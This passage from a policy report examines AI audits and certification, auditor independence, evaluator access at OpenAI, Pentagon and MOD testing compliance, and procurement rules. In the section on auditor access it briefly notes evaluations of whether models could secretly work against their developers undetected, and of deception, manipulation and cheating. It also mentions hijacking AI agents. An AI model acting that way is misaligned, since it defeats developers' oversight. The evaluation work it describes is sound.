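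The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's safety section, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also give the method, the information reviewed, the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

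Much of what the auditor checks is a document the developer wrote. The law requires a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, but it lets the company set the thresholds. One developer might restrict any model that could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, while another might restrict only models that could help a novice make one. An auditor could give both a clean report for following their own rules.

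The audits also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The housing office could not use a clean report to judge whether a chatbot built on the model gives tenants correct answers.

### Whether trust follows quality

techUK says certificates already influence decisions. It reports that investors ask for assurance evidence, insurers take it into account, and buyers have begun to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and its members include companies that sell AI. DSIT says the public cares as much about who does the checking as about how they do it. If so, a superficial audit by a well-known firm could reassure people more than a thorough audit by an unfamiliar one.

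The West Point experiment provides a little direct evidence, since the cadets responded to an uninformative claim of extensive testing. But the claim was a descriptive sentence rather than a certificate from a known body, so the experiment cannot show how strongly a real certificate would affect people.

A certificate can do harm if people respond to it by checking less. Suppose that good chatbots get 2 per cent of answers wrong and bad ones 20 per cent, and that housing staff catch 80 per cent of the errors when a chatbot has no certificate but only 50 per cent when it has one. With the 200 chatbots described above, the results on average would be:

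| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers that reach tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot, no certificates | 74 | 15 |
| Certified by the careful assessor | 28 | 14 |
| Certified by the lax assessor | 66 | 33 |

With the careful assessor, tenants are about as well off as before, and staff save some time. With the lax one, more than twice as many errors get through as with no certificate. To find out which happens in practice, researchers would have to measure both how certified and uncertified products perform and how people react to the label. A survey that found higher trust in certified chatbots would measure only the reaction.

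### Auditors and the companies that pay them

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids the developer to tie the fee to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer also has a reason to prefer a mild report, because the law firm Cooley warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits.

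Evaluators can have close commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. They would receive no fee from Anthropic but would still need to stay on good terms with it.

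It is unclear whether Accenture could do the Illinois audit, because the law does not define "financial interest". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, think specialist AI evaluators may also be ineligible, as many have research relationships with the developers. That reading seems too strict, since the law bars financial interests and does not mention research. Their point that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors is stronger. The writers founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in the answer.

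The usual reply is that companies have long paid the accountants who audit their books. According to Malackowski and Malackowski, the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 turned this auditing into a profession, with rules on independence, documented methods and a partner who signs the audit. Illinois has copied several of these features.

The history of accounting also shows the limits of client-paid audits. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt until the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects auditors and can punish them, and by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Client-paid audits therefore seem workable when somebody else checks the auditor, but neither the accord nor the Illinois law provides for that. AI auditors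 also have few agreed rules on what counts as safe, unlike accountants, who have detailed rules on what counts as a debt.

### What auditors are allowed to see

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first assessments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

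Critics think OpenAI kept too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Mowshowitz still welcomes the assessments, since no law required them and the assessors are credible.

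Control over publication matters as much as control over access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account so readers could allow for it, but they could not know whether the review had changed anything.

Investigators can be short of time as well as access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

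Developers rightly point out that some of their secrets would be dangerous or valuable in the wrong hands, but this justifies limiting what an auditor takes away more than what an auditor sees. The Illinois law follows this distinction by entitling auditors to all the material they reasonably need, while letting the developer make them read it on site and forbid copies or notes. AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have also piloted a secure computing environment for evaluations. The public sees less than auditors do under the Illinois law, because the developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the published report, though it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

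### Checklists and old certificates

Even an auditor with full access may learn little by checking only that documents exist. This is the box-ticking that Marks warned about, and it can lead to "paper safety", as with the Nimrod. Checklists still help ensure that nobody forgets a basic step, and they make audits easier to compare. An auditor can learn more from a checklist by testing the process behind each tick. For example, an auditor at the housing chatbot's supplier could pick 20 complaints at random and trace what happened to each, instead of confirming that the supplier has a complaints policy.

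A certificate can also remain valid after the product it covers has changed. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations agency for digital technology, notes that models now update weekly, so annual certificates quickly become outdated. A chatbot updated every week would be on its 53rd version when a one-year certificate expired. If certification took six months, as under the Common Criteria, the certificate would already be about 26 versions behind when it was issued.

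Older product testing rarely had this difficulty. Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, tested electrical goods because a manufacturer's assurance about its own product was not evidence. A lamp that passed did not change after the customer took it home, so the test result still applied.

Some assessors have responded by testing more often. Desai describes a new American scheme that combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If an agent is updated weekly, a test result could be up to 13 versions old, though many updates will be too small to matter. Other groups are trying rolling audits, but ITU reports that the data is rarely shared outside the organisation that produced it, so buyers cannot use it.

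An update is less likely to invalidate a management certificate than a product certificate, because a management certificate doesn't describe a particular version. For the chatbot itself, the housing office could put the tested version number in the contract, require notice of every change, and rerun the same secret set of questions before accepting a new version.

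## Whether departments follow their own rules

Good test methods protect people only if departments use them on the systems they buy. The most direct evidence about the Pentagon comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO compared the Pentagon's practice with six "tenets" of responsible AI that the department set out in a 2021 memo. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 pieces of work needed to put them into effect, reasoning that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. The tenets have less force than an order. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's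 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these answers:

| Question | Answers |
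|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has your organisation set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine yes |

Good testing includes looking for hazards, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worst. A team that reports no risks may have a safe system or may not have looked hard enough.

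The four projects with no matching requirements are more worrying. Without a requirement that users be able to tell when a target recognition system is in conditions it cannot handle, the system can pass verification even if they cannot tell. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are also a concern, since the Pentagon's test manual requires a monitoring plan. Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still have had time to write one.

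The survey shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are. The Pentagon had 378 AI projects on record in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that its ten cases could not represent the rest. Even if GAO had picked the cases at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 7 to 65 per cent. The answers also describe what officials believed about their projects, which may differ from what testers would have found.

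Some teams faced obstacles they could not remove themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not get the department's responsible AI tools on classified systems, and that the Air Force found suppliers' proprietary models opaque. A team that cannot see a model's training data cannot confirm that its independent test data are new to the model.

### A small office and a council that stopped meeting

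The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help such teams. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, but only three people were in place in February 2026. The council through which different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased.

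By April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A project team may therefore find that a tool or procedure the department promised in 2022 does not exist. The list also covers matters such as training and the appointment of staff, so the incomplete 45 per cent is not the share of AI projects that went untested.

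GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the division's parent office was being restructured, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through. NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, asked the Pentagon when it would make the changes and got no answer.

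### The order to move faster

GAO's survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon made speed its main aim for AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy rests on the judgement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Several of the orders affect testing directly:

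- Suppliers' newest models should be in use within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to do this becomes a main criterion for buying a model.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, a list that includes test and evaluation and certification.
- A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Project leaders report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI.

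Hegseth also changed what the department means by responsible AI. The tenets had concerned trust, verification and oversight, and he added that models must be free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. A model could meet both new conditions and still be unreliable, for example by failing to detect half of the lorries in a desert.

Departments could still test models under a 30-day limit. Software can put thousands of questions to a new model in a day, and a department with a good set of secret questions could reuse them for every release. Tests with people are harder to fit in, so the limit would encourage departments to test the model alone, which is a poor guide to how well people and the model will perform as a team.

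Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate each project within six months. He set no test that Agent Network must pass first, although he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to write criteria for "robust experimentation". A demonstration can show that the agents work on the day, but not how often they will fail. Richard and colleagues found that public test methods cannot yet support broad claims about agents in command systems, so the Pentagon is rushing to field one of the hardest kinds of AI to test.

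The White House memorandum of June 2026, by contrast, requires testing for all AI that national security agencies adopt. A Pentagon board presumably cannot waive a presidential order, but it might be able to waive the department's own, more detailed rules on how to test.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's argument deserves consideration because delay can kill people too. If the lorry-finding program would spot ammunition lorries that tired analysts miss, every month of extra testing leaves soldiers exposed to that ammunition. An enemy that adopts AI quickly will not wait for the Pentagon's committees, which Hegseth complained work in cycles of "months and years". Test results also go out of date. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a year-long trial may precisely measure how well the program finds lorries under camouflage the enemy no longer uses.

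There is also evidence that the Pentagon's usual way of testing needed reform. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a December 2025 GAO finding that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. Testers who are involved late find faults after they have become expensive to fix, which makes testing slower and more unpopular.

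Hegseth's alternative is continuous experimentation in the field, with feedback from users within days. Extra funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. The Pentagon's Project Agincourt is similarly to use exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. Testing in the field has an advantage over laboratory testing because the users, weather and enemy are real.

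Its weakness is that, as with monitoring in service, analysts tend to notice the lorry program's false alarms but not its misses. If the Pentagon funded whichever program analysts used most, it could end up with one that raises few false alarms but misses a third of the lorries. Measuring the program's effect on the mission might reveal this, but only if somebody counts the missed lorries afterwards.

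Field experiments also risk rare disasters. Combat did expose the weakness in how the Patriot battery classified aircraft in 2003, but two people died. Field experiments are much safer when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as with a tool that drafts supply requests. Hegseth is probably right that the department has been too slow with such tools. But his strategy applies the same urgency to systems that help choose targets, where a mistake may do serious harm that can't be reversed.

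### Fewer people to check the tests

Rapid fielding is riskier because the Pentagon cut its independent testers beforehand rather than strengthening them. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed when soldiers used them. The office oversees the armed forces' operational tests and wrote the manual for running those tests on AI.

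On 27 May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones and ended its contractors' support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified this by an internal review that had found redundant work and functions the law did not require. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows what happened to the office's authorised civilian posts and its workload:

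| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

The workload rose from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, even after staffing partly recovered. This increase understates the loss of oversight, because the office no longer monitors 92 of the programmes. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of one support contract also cut off their access to test data for about two months.

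These opinions come from staff who had just lost most of their colleagues, so they might be expected to dislike the change. GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the staff describe a plausible way for faults to go unseen, and nobody can look up how many faults go undocumented. The cuts covered weapons of all kinds, so their effect on AI in particular is unknown.

Fast-moving programmes may avoid the office's oversight altogether. It oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier", a quicker route for developing and buying weapons, according to GAO figures in the letter from Senator Warren's office. Some staff suspected that the armed forces might use this route to avoid certain tests. The letter also criticises the Pentagon for having removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, which makes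 it harder for outsiders to learn what the remaining testers found.

Congress responded in the defence act for the 2026 financial year by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The senators and representatives who signed the letter argue that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. They are critics of Hegseth, but GAO's staffing figures lend some support to their argument.

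### What the MOD found when it examined itself

Britain has no equally detailed outside review of defence AI. The main evidence is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first annual statements from the senior officers whom JSP 936 made responsible for AI. Seventeen defence organisations have such an officer, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

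The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most understood well where they used AI, though a few had not started to use it. The main difficulty reported in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The ministry also admits that it has not finished turning its general policy into instructions for particular uses.

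Buying AI was another weak point. The officers wanted more consistent contract terms and more experts to support the checks. Without them, the ministry sees a risk of duplicated work, particularly where an organisation is not mature enough to be an "intelligent customer". Such a buyer could be unable to tell whether a supplier's test report was based on the supplier's own data.

The ministry still concludes overall that each organisation's governance matches its level of AI activity. That is hard to reconcile with a universal shortage of qualified people, unless the organisations are not yet doing much with AI. If so, the match will not last, because the ministry expects to move many more systems from research into service.

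The review cannot show whether projects comply with JSP 936. It does not give the number of AI systems, or how many met the mandatory requirements, failed a test or went into service with a plan to comply later. The senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves. Their statements must rest on auditable evidence, but that does not mean anyone has audited it. The summary also promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published version lists none.

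GAO's survey covers only ten projects, but it is more useful to an outsider than this because it reports how many officials gave an unwelcome answer. The MOD could publish something similar without revealing secrets, such as the number of projects that entered service without meeting every "must".

Parliament has been more critical. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee described a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric on AI and reality. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found poor compliance among civilian departments. Central departments are supposed to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in dealings with the public. Only 33 had appeared by January 2025, and people cannot ask how a tool was tested if they don't know a department uses it.

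### How buying can enforce testing

NIST cannot require suppliers to run tests, but customers can make testing a condition of sale. On 3 April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memos telling American civilian agencies to do this. The memos add to a long list of AI requirements on federal agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which predates the Pentagon review, counted 94.

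The first memo, M-25-21, governs agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that wants a model to help decide disability claims, for example, must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use, train its operators and give claimants a way to appeal. If the supplier won't reveal how the model works, the agency can test it by submitting sample claims and examining the answers. Agencies had a year to comply with these rules or stop using any system that didn't.

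The memo sets no pass mark, so the agency still decides how many wrong answers are too many. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by justifying the waiver in writing and reporting it to the budget office, and there is an exemption for small pilots. These exceptions are sensible in moderation, but an agency could avoid the rules by repeatedly extending its pilots.

The second memo, M-25-22, covers purchases. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep evaluating a system's performance and risks after buying it. This matters because the supplier may replace the model during the contract. Neither memo applies to national security systems.

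The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, is trying to make such checks easier. It runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try models from several companies. In March 2026 it partnered with CAISI to evaluate AI for the platform. One central evaluation could save dozens of agencies from repeating the work, and CAISI has skills, such as finding ways to hijack an AI agent, that few of them could afford. The disability office would still have to test the model on its own disability claims.

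A draft GSA contract clause would give the government a right to evaluate the AI it buys. An agency would then not depend on the supplier's goodwill for access, and the supplier could not use its terms of service to block a test. But the agency would still need people who could design the test, and it could choose not to run one.

Agencies have also been slow to learn from one another's contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the Pentagon, GSA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. All four agreed to change this. Until they do, a purchasing officer may leave out a clause that a colleague in another agency already knows to include.

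### What binds and what is advice

The word "must" has a different force in each of these documents:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| US statutes on operational testing | The Pentagon | Congress can change the law, and some programmes fall outside it |
| The President's June 2026 memorandum | National security agencies | Outsiders cannot enforce it in court |
| Pentagon test manual and Directive 3000.09 | The armed forces and defence agencies | The department can grant waivers |
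| Pentagon responsible AI tenets | In practice, nobody firmly | Teams can leave them out of their requirements |
| JSP 936 | MOD project teams | A team can plan to comply later |
| Budget office memos | US civilian agencies | Waivers and pilots |
| A contract clause on evaluation | The supplier, once both sides have signed | The agency may not use its right |
| NIST guidance and the British civil service testing framework | Nobody, unless a contract or other rule adopts them | Anyone can ignore them |

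When rules conflict with a deadline, departments are more likely to follow the binding ones. Programme managers in the Pentagon now have orders to deploy new models within 30 days as well as legal duties. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for these managers, sets Hegseth's strategy beside the binding provisions of the 2026 defence act. Managers cannot drop a test that a statute requires, but a test that rests only on the tenets is much easier to drop, especially if their superiors see a monthly figure for speed of deployment and none for the number of tests skipped.
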